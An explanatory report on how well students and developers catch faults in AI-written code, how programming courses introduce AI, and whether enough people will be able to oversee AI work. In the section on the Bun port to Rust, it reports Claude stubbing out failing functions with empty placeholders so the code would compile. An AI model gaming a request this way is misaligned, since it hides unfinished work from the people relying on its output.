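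Participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although noticing it required knowledge of marketing, not programming.

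People were better at criticising what the AI had said than at noticing what it had left out. The same weakness makes it hard to spot a missing case in a specification, such as the empty list in Rainfall.

In the second survey, 18 new participants saw the analyses as numbered steps, and half of them also saw two alternative methods the AI could have used at each step. Numbered steps alone helped people find the pricing flaw, which eight of nine found. Only four of the nine who also saw alternatives found it, perhaps because the extra technical detail distracted them. On four other tasks, however, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups are too small to show which format is better.

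The surveys can't measure a false-alarm rate because every analysis was flawed. Some criticisms were wrong, though, such as one manager's belief that a model needs more data for testing than for training. Virk and Liu also found that the ability to judge alternatives was unrelated to professional experience or time spent on the task.

### Do experienced programmers do better?

No experiment seems to have given students, new graduates and experienced developers the same faulty AI-written programs and compared how many faults each group found. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its 86 participants could all read Python, and two-thirds were professional developers.

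An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. The assertions in the experiment stated postconditions, which are conditions that should hold when a function finishes, so participants were judging small AI-written specifications. Each person saw ten short, correct functions, each paired with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and judged whether the assertion described the function properly. Half of the assertions were correct.

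Participants rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and approved 73.9% of the correct ones, wrongly rejecting about 26%. This is better than guessing, since someone who rejected 26% of the assertions at random would catch only about 26% of the incorrect ones. But participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The hardest example tested a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The faulty assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it checked for [1, 1] instead. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion approved it.

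People who correctly rejected a faulty assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Plain-English comments did not help, even when they were accurate. When comments left out part of what the assertion checked, people were less accurate than with accurate comments and more confident than with no comment.

Neither programming experience nor practice with assertions or AI tools predicted how well participants did. This suggests that a few years in a job won't automatically teach new developers to spot this kind of error. It doesn't show that learning to program is unnecessary, because all the participants could already program. Experiments on what students retain after working with AI are better evidence on that question. Participants were 27 on average, so the study provides little evidence about people with decades of experience.

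Ten other programmers then did five of these tasks while thinking aloud. They made most of their mistakes on tasks where they relied partly on intuition. They often worked through an example that would break an assertion, but usually only to confirm a suspicion that it was wrong. A course could teach students to look for such an example every time. In the survey, participants judged the assertions by reading them, whereas a developer at work could also run them on a few awkward inputs.

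Telling people that an AI wrote code may not make them review it much more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners, who averaged seven years' experience, as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants. Reviewers spent longer looking at the sections labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change.

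The researchers put faults into all four files but did not count how many the reviewers found. That is a pity, because these participants' detection rate would be the most useful to know.

For comparison, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that six AI reviewers accepted 1.0% of faulty programs and rejected 10.6% of correct ones. The table applies these rates, and those of the programmers who judged assertions, to the earlier example of 100 changes with 10 faults.

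| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faults accepted | Flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in the example | 60% | 20% | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| Programmers, from Kaufman and Murali | 49% | 26% | 5 | 28 | 5 |
| AI reviewers | 99% | 10.6% | 0 | 19 | 10 |

The comparison is rough because the programmers judged assertions, while the AI reviewers judged programs written for benchmark problems, which come with clear task descriptions. Even so, the AI reviewers find nearly all the errors that show up in a self-contained program, so a student who can find only those errors is competing with them. The AI reviewers did worse on correct programs, rejecting 14.0% of them when the prompt also asked for an explanation and 16.0% with the longest prompt.

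### Which errors are left to find?

The largest recent count of errors in AI-written code is *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026). It classifies 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. About 61% did not compile. Many of the mistakes were basic, such as undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types. Programs also lacked checks on input or memory use, which can cause crashes or security holes.

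These numbers don't give an error rate, because the collection includes only failures. The models were mostly small or old, with GPT-4.1-mini among the stronger ones. A coding agent would find most of the basic mistakes itself. Missing safety checks are harder to find, because a program without them may run normally until it receives an unusual input. Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, the ones a human reviewer most needs to catch, because they are difficult to classify reliably on a large scale.

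Newer models still make mistakes when they discuss code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined AI answers from long sessions of work on a program written entirely by AI. Claude and Codex, acting as judges, found errors in about 6% of the checkable factual statements and about 10% of the explanations of how something worked or what had caused a fault. A human researcher rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with more than 93% of them in every category.

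Students who debug with AI rely most often on its explanations of what is causing the bug. If one explanation in ten is wrong, a student who asks for five during a project has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong one. To catch it, the student would have to test each explanation, for example by changing the suspected line and seeing whether the failure goes away.

Other errors depend on knowledge that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test of AI reviewers on functions with one planted bug each. When the bug was visible in the code, Claude found it every time. In a second set, each function broke a professional convention. One calculated insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year, and another called for aircraft maintenance only when both the hours and the number of flights had passed their limits, though either should have been enough.

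On this second set, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function. Claude could recognise a wrong tax calculation from the arithmetic. But when a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values, Claude criticised something else in all five reviews and said the method was correct.

The test had only five functions in each set, but it shows where people could still contribute. A computer science student is unlikely to know the rules of aircraft maintenance either. Someone who does may not be able to read code, and the marketing professionals often missed flaws in their own field. Somebody has to learn the rule from the expert and write it into a specification or a test, which is a different skill from reading programs carefully.

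### From the course to the job

No published study from the new courses described so far follows their students into work. It would be early for one, because the electives built around coding agents began in 2025 or 2026 and their first graduates have been in jobs for little more than a year at most. There is no direct evidence that these graduates catch more errors than other new developers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used one company's records on developers in general to test whether AI-written changes needed more repair. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, its author submitted a bug fix in the same project 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But the author also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, so these developers seem to have been busier overall. The remaining difference of 0.3 points was well within what chance would produce.

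The low number of fixes is mildly reassuring about the code, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers caught errors. If the agents made few mistakes, the number would stay low even if nobody read the code. The analysis also counted only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it would miss faults that a colleague repaired or that nobody had found yet.

The experiments suggest that new developers who read short, subtle AI-written code without running it may miss about half the faults and still feel confident. Those whose task doesn't mention a kind of fault, such as a security hole, may miss nearly all faults of that kind. Employers can address the second problem without waiting for better-trained graduates by requiring static analysis and naming the risks that reviewers have to check.

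A university could test an agent elective by giving the same mix of correct and faulty AI-written code changes to students who took it and to students who applied but didn't get a place. Brown's course had far more applicants than places, so it could have supplied both groups, but a fair comparison would have required the instructors to choose among suitable applicants by lottery. Repeating the test a year after graduation would show whether any advantage lasted.

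## Must students learn to write code before they can check it?

A department that wants its graduates to be able to check AI-written code has to decide what beginners should do first. Teachers who keep AI out of the first year often rely on an argument like this:

1. To check a program, a person needs a mental model of code, meaning a working idea of what each line does when the program runs.
2. People build that model by writing code.
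3. Students should therefore learn to write code before they use AI to write it.

The faulty median function shows why the argument is attractive. A student with a good mental model can picture the sorted list, see that the function picks a single position, and wonder what happens when two elements share the middle. Without that model, a student sees a short line containing "sorted" and thinks it looks about right.

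### Three courses that order things differently

BYU-Idaho follows the argument closely. Students do all the foundational work themselves for two semesters, and teachers bring in AI once students are proficient. Nathan Jack, who chairs the department, and his colleagues consulted employers from Apple and Google to small start-ups. The employers wanted graduates who could use AI, but described it to him as a "magnifier" that helps good programmers do more and makes weak programmers' problems bigger. That is a good reason to teach students to program well, but it doesn't show that they have to learn to program before they use AI. The department does not appear to have published any comparison of its students with others.

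BYU-Idaho, too, has students practice reading code as well as writing it. In one exercise, teachers hand out code on paper and students explain in pencil what it does.

Brown University's CSCI 0111E, an experimental section for beginners that began in autumn 2026, combines AI with hand-written code. Most of the course is a series of design projects, mainly about organising and processing data. For each project, the class writes specifications for the program's structure, behaviour and testing, and discusses them in peer reviews. Students then build the program by hand, have an AI build it, or do both and compare the results. They use only AI chat tools for the first two months and start using agents in the last month.

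Brown University gives three reasons for this design. First, agents let people with little experience build small systems that could affect others, so departments have a responsibility to teach beginners how to work with agents. Second, thinking critically about programs depends on a strong mental model, which people form by making things, such as by writing code by hand. Third, agents are seductive, so students need activities and incentives that help them decide when to use one. Brown agrees that checking code requires a mental model and that writing code helps build it, but does not conclude that students must do all the writing first.

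Kathi Fisler, who teaches the course, wants to find out how well novices can specify systems slightly beyond what they could program themselves, and whether comparing several solutions improves their mental models. She chose not to study how her students compare with students who only write code by hand, arguing that this would need a control group and that agents "aren't going away." But a department choosing between her design and BYU-Idaho's would want that comparison, because her students give up some coding time for other work.

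The University of California, San Diego (UCSD) has gone further than Brown and has published results. *CS1-LLM* (Vadaparty, Padala and colleagues, 2024) describes a first programming course there that used language models from the beginning. The course spent less time on syntax and writing code from scratch, and more on explaining code, testing it, and breaking large problems into small functions that a model can write. Students used GitHub Copilot as an assistant inside the code editor, not as an agent working alone.

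In *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes*, Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether students in the course had fallen behind. Their final exam included seven questions from an older international study of beginners who had learned without AI. Five questions asked students to trace code, which means working out by hand what it does, and two asked what a piece of code was for. The 535 students did about as well as the international average. They did about 11% better on the one question that asked for an explanation in plain English, but an error in that question left only 250 usable answers.

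The comparison is loose because the course had no control group, and UCSD's students may be stronger or weaker than the international average to begin with. None of the seven questions required students to find a fault. The students also wrote a fair amount of code. The homework included coding problems, which teachers encouraged them to do mostly without Copilot, and about half the grade came from exam questions that they answered without AI. The results suggest that a course can introduce AI in the first week without hurting students' ability to trace code, but they don't show that students can skip writing code.

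At the end of the course, a quarter of the students who answered the survey worried that they relied on Copilot too much, and one wrote that they struggled to code without it. Vadaparty and colleagues call it an open question whether beginners still need to write code from scratch.

### How much of checking needs a mental model of code?

Students can sometimes test code without understanding it. Anyone who knows what a median is can try a median function on an even-length list and see whether the answer is right.

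Other faults, such as security holes, are harder to find from the outside. Someone who understands code has a better idea of which inputs are likely to cause trouble, and can repair a fault without asking the AI to try again. Students do need a mental model for these tasks, and the Northeastern experiment suggests that one programming course often doesn't give them a good enough one.

A good mental model is not enough to check code well. In a study by Kaufman and Murali, programmers judging AI-written assertions missed many of the faulty ones. The experienced programmers did no better than the others, so more practice in writing code might not have helped.

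### Do students have to write code to build the model?

Long before AI could write programs, several researchers favoured teaching students to read code before writing it. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (2008) found that students who were good at tracing code, or at explaining it in plain English, also tended to be good at writing it. Later researchers treated this as possible evidence of a hierarchy, in which students learn to trace and explain code before they can write it, though the 2008 study had only 38 students.

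*Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with more than 600 students in a Python course. The study compared 151 ways in which tracing, explaining, writing and putting lines of code in order might depend on one another. The original hierarchy ranked 9th on one of the four exams and 125th on another, and several other arrangements fitted the results equally well. Students who are good at one of these skills are usually good at the rest, so exam scores can't show which skill they should learn first.

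*Mining Hierarchies with Conviction* (2024) reached a firmer conclusion from students' scores on similar skills. It found that tracing was a prerequisite for writing and explaining code, and that writing and explaining later developed together. The same doubt applies, since this study also relied on scores.

Fowler and colleagues describe a teaching experiment that offers better evidence. Students took a test in writing code, spent a session on tracing problems, and then took another writing test. They improved, particularly in their syntax. If tracing code makes students better at writing it, they are probably learning something about how programs work without writing any.

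The older research gives some support to teaching beginners to read code before they write it, and more support to teaching the two skills together. It doesn't support the claim that beginners have to write code before they can read it. But the students in those studies traced short programs that teachers had chosen. Beginners who read AI-written code may get a much longer program full of features they have never seen.

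### What people learn when AI writes the code

The case for writing code first also depends on what students lose when they let an AI write it for them. Bergh and Vassar tested this in an experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (September 2026). At the University of New South Wales, 55 undergraduates around the end of their first programming course had 30 minutes to write three short C programs. The researchers gave 29 of them ChatGPT and let the other 26 use Google with its AI features turned off.

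Afterwards, the students answered ten questions from memory about the tasks. Some were about general programming ideas and others were about details of the programs they had just submitted. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later. The averages were:

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Time spent on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
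| Recall score straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Two days after the session, 41% of the students who had used ChatGPT couldn't recall any line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap in recall already existed when the session ended.

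It is easier to remember code that you have typed, so the recall test favoured the students without AI. It also didn't measure whether students could find a mistake. The students without AI spent almost 50% longer on the tasks, and may have learned more only because of the extra time. Bergh and Vassar didn't adjust for this because they considered the time saved part of ChatGPT's effect. That is sensible for measuring the overall effect of AI, but it leaves open whether students who used ChatGPT would have caught up if they had spent the saved time studying the code.

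Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something closer to checking. Their randomised trial, run through a research programme at Anthropic, had 52 participants who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

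The quiz covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. It did not ask participants to write code, because the researchers thought syntax mistakes would distort the scores and are easy to fix with AI or a web search. According to Anthropic, people who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The people with AI finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

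The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. This breakdown is less reliable than the overall result because the paper shows it only in a chart and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that participants without AI got more practice at debugging, while those with AI mostly received code that worked the first time. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works.

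More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and those who worked without AI had higher average scores at every level of experience. All the participants had already learned to write code, yet using AI still reduced what they learned about a new library. This is a problem for a department that hopes two semesters without AI will protect its students afterwards, because graduates will keep meeting new libraries and languages throughout their careers.

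The assistant in the trial could only chat, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they need less from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this. Its 59 computer science students, who averaged more than five years of coding experience, wrote a program with either an agent or a chatbot and then extended it. The students with agents were productive, but they understood their code less well and found it harder to extend.

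Over longer periods, the evidence is less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners, most of them at university. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had not when the final test was taken without AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.36 to a gain of 0.24. They scored 0.76 higher when they could also use AI in the test. In an earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novices who had practised with Codex did about as well without it as those who had never used it, both immediately and a week later.

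These studies, published from 2023 to 2025, used older models, and probably none covered students who handed whole projects to an agent. But Shen and Tamkin measured the effects of a single session in which they had told people to work as fast as possible. A student on a ten-week course can also learn the same material from lectures, exercises and revision before the exam. So even if students learn less in a single session with AI, the loss may make little difference by the end of a course that makes them practise without it.

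### What changed after ChatGPT

*Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) covers one assignment at Carnegie Mellon University over ten semesters, five before ChatGPT appeared and five after. Students in a cloud computing course had to find the most influential users in a set of Twitter data, which took as few as 40 new lines of code. They could submit as often as they liked and got a score each time. The course banned AI for this work. The instructors hardly changed the assignment between autumn 2020 and spring 2025, so the researchers could compare 2,066 submissions from 721 enrolments.

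After 2022, students began changing far more of their code between submissions. The paper gives two figures for the growth in the average change, which either almost tripled or quadrupled. The median number of submissions rose from two to three, and from spring 2024 each new submission raised the score by less. The final programs also became longer. These changes suggest that students were pasting in a new version from an AI each time, whereas earlier students made a small repair and tried again.

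Final scores on the assignment hardly changed, with nearly everyone getting full marks in almost every semester. Scores on the individual projects fell slightly, but the median stayed at about 94%, so Carnegie Mellon did not see a jump in failing grades like Berkeley's. Team project scores rose, possibly because students got help from AI.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that some students rely on AI too much and are learning less. Students who made bigger changes between submissions scored slightly lower on their individual projects (correlation −0.16), but this was already true before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also could not observe AI use directly. They inferred it from the size of the changes, and some students may have copied solutions from earlier years.

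The study is better evidence of how students practise than of what they know. Almost all the participants were graduate students, and the course assumed they were already proficient in Java or Python. Although they had learned to write code first, as BYU-Idaho recommends, many seem to have stopped working through their errors in small steps once they had an easier option.

### Does it depend on how students use AI?

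Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the people who had used AI and sorted those people into six groups. The groups' average quiz scores were very different.

| How they used AI | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
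| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, who averaged 67%. The two people at the top of the table had AI write their code. If that result held up in a larger group, it would count against the idea that people have to write code to understand it. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better than people who pasted it in, so typing itself probably teaches little.

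But two people are far too few to rely on, and the participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked good questions may already have been more curious or better programmers. Anthropic does not claim that the way people used AI caused the difference in scores.

A larger experiment made some students explain themselves before they could use AI. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) compared novices who could use AI freely with novices who had to pass an "explanation gate" first. Both groups produced equally good programs. They then had to repair a fault with the AI switched off. *Knowledge Markers* (2026), which summarises the experiment, describes the fault as a race condition, a bug that appears when parts of a program run in an unlucky order. It gives these results:

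| | Students who repaired the fault |
|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI, after giving an explanation | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| AI without restrictions | 6 of 26 (23%) |

This is the best evidence that beginners can use AI and still learn to repair code, a skill closer to checking than what a memory test measures. The students who had to explain did almost as well as those without AI. But with 26 students in each group, the results are compatible with anything from 33 percentage points worse to 18 points better. As in Auckland, the students also knew something was wrong because the program failed, so the experiment did not test whether they would have noticed a fault by themselves.

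Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two competitive programmers can produce the same work with AI while one uses it to replace practice and the other uses it to get more out of practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI help, such as more programs that were right the first time and fewer quick attempts at debugging. The results fit the idea that qualifying contests without AI admit people who use it to support their practice and keep out those who use it as a substitute, but Yao could not see who had used AI.

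The effect of AI on students probably depends on how they use it, but that doesn't settle when beginners should start, because using it well may require knowing some programming. A beginner who doesn't know what a loop does, for example, may not know what to ask about one. In the eye-tracking study *The Widening Gap*, the students who used AI well often already had a solution in mind.

Teachers may be able to help students use AI to learn. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a required introductory course at a large North American university. In the eighth week, some students got only a short reminder about using AI to learn, while others worked through examples or practised writing prompts with automated feedback. Brief instruction improved students' prompts for learning, but students who can write good prompts in an exercise may still ask for the whole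 answer when a deadline is close.

### Teachers learned in conditions that no longer exist

Most people who now teach students to check AI-written code spent years writing their own first. Their students may need to do the same, but the teachers' experience doesn't show that another route would fail, because nearly everyone who learned to program before 2022 learned this way and there is hardly anybody to compare them with. Their experience does show that writing code for years can produce a good reviewer, but not which part of those years mattered, since they also read other people's code, got stuck, and spent a lot of time hunting for their own mistakes.

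Today's students can't easily repeat that experience, even if their teachers want them to. Their teachers often had to work through a bug themselves, but a student can now have AI fix it in seconds. Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep participants from using AI when they piloted their trial. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers got people to comply only after moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings.

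A department can supervise classes and exams, and BYU-Idaho's pencil exercises would be hard to hand over to an AI. But students used to do much of their programming practice at home. Two semesters without AI may in practice be a few supervised hours a week, plus homework that some students do with AI and some without. A study of such a course would measure the effect of the rule against AI, which could be much smaller than the effect of writing code unaided.

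The instructors of a data visualisation course described in *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) taught D3.js, a library for drawing interactive charts, before they let students use AI coding tools. They write that they "still do not know" how much low-level coding students need first. Students may miss the foundations if AI is introduced too early, but introducing it too late leaves little time to teach them to work with it. At Northwestern, Bardach and Murrah would have students wait two years, which is half of most American degrees.

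### What would settle the question?

In 2022, before ChatGPT, Fowler and colleagues suggested teaching the skills in different orders and comparing the results, because exam scores can't show which order is best. Four skills can be taught in 24 orders, too many for one university to try with separate classes, so they proposed randomly assigning each student an order within an online tutor.

A test of the argument for writing first needs fewer groups. A large introductory course could randomly assign its students to one of three versions with the same number of hours:

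- Students write code without AI for the first half of the course, then review, test and repair AI-written code.
- Students do both from the first week, as at Brown.
- Students trace, explain, test and repair AI-written code throughout, but never write a whole program themselves.

The third version is essential, although teachers may be reluctant to try it. If researchers compared only the first two, they could find out when students should write code, but not whether they have to. Students would also have to write their code in supervised labs, because otherwise many in the first group would probably use AI.

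At the end, the researchers would measure every student's detection and false-alarm rates on the same AI-written programs. Students would judge some programs only by reading them and others with the option of running tests, then repair a program without AI. If people need to write code to build a mental model, the third group should do worse at reading and repairing, even if it does equally well at testing.

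The researchers should then teach everyone an unfamiliar library, with AI available, and repeat the measurements. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that even experienced programmers can learn less at that stage if they use AI. A follow-up a year later would show whether an early advantage had lasted.

To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 175 students in each, or 525 for all three. The UCSD course had 556, so one large university could run the experiment in a single term if few students dropped out. It would be harder to support the students in the least successful group, since later courses would expect them to know what the others had learned. Comparing the two tracks planned at the University of Illinois Chicago would be easier, but fair only if the department assigns students to them at random. If students choose, those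 who already know some programming may prefer one track, and the results would partly reflect that earlier knowledge.

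## Will there be enough people able to oversee AI systems' work?

Better courses can make graduates better at checking AI-generated work, but the number of capable overseers also depends on how many students choose computing and whether employers give them a chance to gain experience. The number of overseers needed depends on how much AI-generated work requires human review.

### What the work consists of

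People oversee AI systems' work in several ways, and degrees prepare students for some of them much better than others.

| Task | What the person does | Closest practice in the new courses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting an agent's code | Decides from tests, reading and the specification whether a change does what it should | Code reviews at Brown and Texas |
| Testing a model | Collects examples with known answers, runs the model on them, and estimates how often and in what ways it goes wrong | UCSD's second assignment, Saarland's seminar |
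| Auditing a deployed system | Examines records of what a system did in real use, and checks whether the staff in charge could step in and did | Hardly any |

UCSD's students have to argue that their test examples are adequate, which is the main difficulty of small-scale model testing. Memari and Rudolph's framework comes closest to teaching auditing, as it asks students to log what a team of agents did and analyse the risks. But those students would be examining a system they had built themselves. An auditor usually has to examine somebody else's system from incomplete records, and needs to know the rules of the field where people use it.

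Auditing may be hard to teach because companies own the records, which often contain personal information. A university could instead use records from its own AI systems. Bar-Ilan's AI examiner, for example, produced hundreds of exam transcripts with marks. With the students' permission, a department could remove the names from such a collection and ask a class to look for unfair marks.

### Engineers already write less and supervise more

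Working engineers were moving towards supervision before coding agents became common. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. They analysed 158 responses to the first survey and 101 to the second, and 95 people answered both. In the second, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant, and 2% said they spent more.

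Vella and Blincoe also compared time spent creating software (designing, writing and restructuring code) with time spent checking it (reviewing, testing and debugging). Among engineers who responded both times, the balance moved towards checking. The change was statistically significant but modest, and neither the time spent creating nor the time spent checking changed significantly by itself. Reviewing was the only activity that took more time on average with AI, and the increase was slight. Engineers thought they spent less time testing than they would have without AI.

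That is odd if engineers are checking more. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers do much of their checking while the code is still appearing in the editor, and don't count it as testing or review. They propose a new category, "supervisory engineering work", with three parts:

- Directing means stating what is wanted, giving the AI context, and trying again when the output misses the point.
- Evaluating means reading the output and deciding what to accept, change or reject.
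- Correcting means fixing errors and fitting the code into the existing program.

A code review course teaches students to evaluate code and, to some extent, correct it. Directing an AI system happens before there is any code to review, so it is closer to the specification exercises at Northeastern.

The study recorded engineers' impressions rather than measuring how they spent their time, and it left out people who had given up on AI tools. Two-fifths of the first sample lived in New Zealand. The data also predate today's agents, so the shift has probably gone further.

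Supervising can be unpleasant, and people may do it badly for that reason. Vella and Blincoe cite older research by Endsley and Kiris, who found that people who had been watching an automated decision aid were slower to take over when it failed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such monitoring jobs "very boring but very responsible". In Vella and Blincoe's own data, the share of engineers who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27% in six months. At both times, 84% said it had made them more productive.

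A newer survey suggests that supervising AI may also be lonelier. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) surveyed 48 people, most of them software engineers, between June and September 2026. Respondents rated 26 activities twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. With AI, they reported talking less with colleagues about technical problems, using a debugger less, and having less control over the code. Those with at least five years' experience reported bigger changes. Junior engineers learn a lot from talking to colleagues, so talking less could make it harder for them to become good supervisors. The survey can't show this, because only 14 respondents had less than five years' experience and all 48 were volunteers, mostly recruited online or from one university.

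### Half a million lines in 11 days

One person can now have AI write far more code than one person can read. In May 2026, for example, Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, his popular program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. After 11 days the new version passed every existing test, and Sumner merged it into the main project. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

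A study of code review at Cisco in 2006 gives a rough idea of how long it would take to read that much code carefully. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change before it entered the project. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found fewer faults when they went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and recommends stopping after about an hour. At more than 1,000 lines an hour, it concludes, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. At 400 lines an hour, the reading times are:

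| What somebody would read | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The original Zig program | 535,496 | 1,339 |
| Everything the port added to the project | 1,009,272 | 2,523 |

A person reading for three separate hours a day would need more than a year and a half of working days to read the shorter of the two. It would have taken 41 such people to finish within the 11 days. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person over three hours to read.

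The figure of 400 lines an hour is old, and the company that sold the review software analysed the data. A translation might be quicker to read than new code, or slower, because the reader has to compare two languages. But even at 1,000 lines an hour, the original would take 535 hours to read, about twice the 264 hours in 11 days.

Sumner relied mostly on other checks:

- Bun already had a large set of tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux there were more than 60,000 tests containing 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and the team did not skip or delete any.
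- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for ways in which it was wrong.
- Sumner read a lot of the Rust code next to the Zig code, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences.
- After the merge, the team had Claude carry out 11 rounds of security review. It also set up software that feeds generated inputs to parts of the program around the clock.

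Sumner spent much of his time correcting the process. When he asked for code that would compile, for example, Claude replaced some of the functions causing errors with empty placeholders, which met the literal request but defeated its purpose. Claude had also been adding long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within a few hours.

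The team knows of 19 things that the port broke, and has fixed them all. Most broke because code that looked the same in Zig and Rust behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also performed a necessary step. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so the step happened only in the developers' version. Someone comparing the two programs line by line could easily have missed this without knowing that rule about Rust.

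Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result. His account is still useful because it describes the mistakes in detail. But the project was unusually easy to check, because the new program was meant to do what the old one did and the team had spent years writing tests. A team building something new has no old program to compare against and no existing tests. Sumner had also worked on Bun for five years, experience no new graduate has.

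### Fewer students, after a long boom

The number of people training for this work in the United States is falling. Enrolment in computer and information science fell from a year earlier by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published in October. Undergraduate enrolment in all subjects rose by 0.6%. Only about 46% of institutions had reported, and the final figures are due in January (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026).

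The preliminary figures show a continuing decline in computer science enrolment. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that enrolment fell 8.4% at four-year colleges in spring 2026 and 14.0% at graduate level in autumn 2025. If the preliminary graduate figure holds, graduate enrolment has fallen by roughly 23% in two years. Of the students who started a bachelor's degree in computer science in autumn 2024, 85.0% were still studying a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields, compared with 93.1% in engineering.

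Some departments have shrunk much faster than the average. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026). At Stanford, the number of computer science bachelor's degrees fell by 70, or almost 14%, in 2026 (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most students who started a four-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2030, so the fall in enrolment will reduce the number of new graduates for several years even if it stops now.

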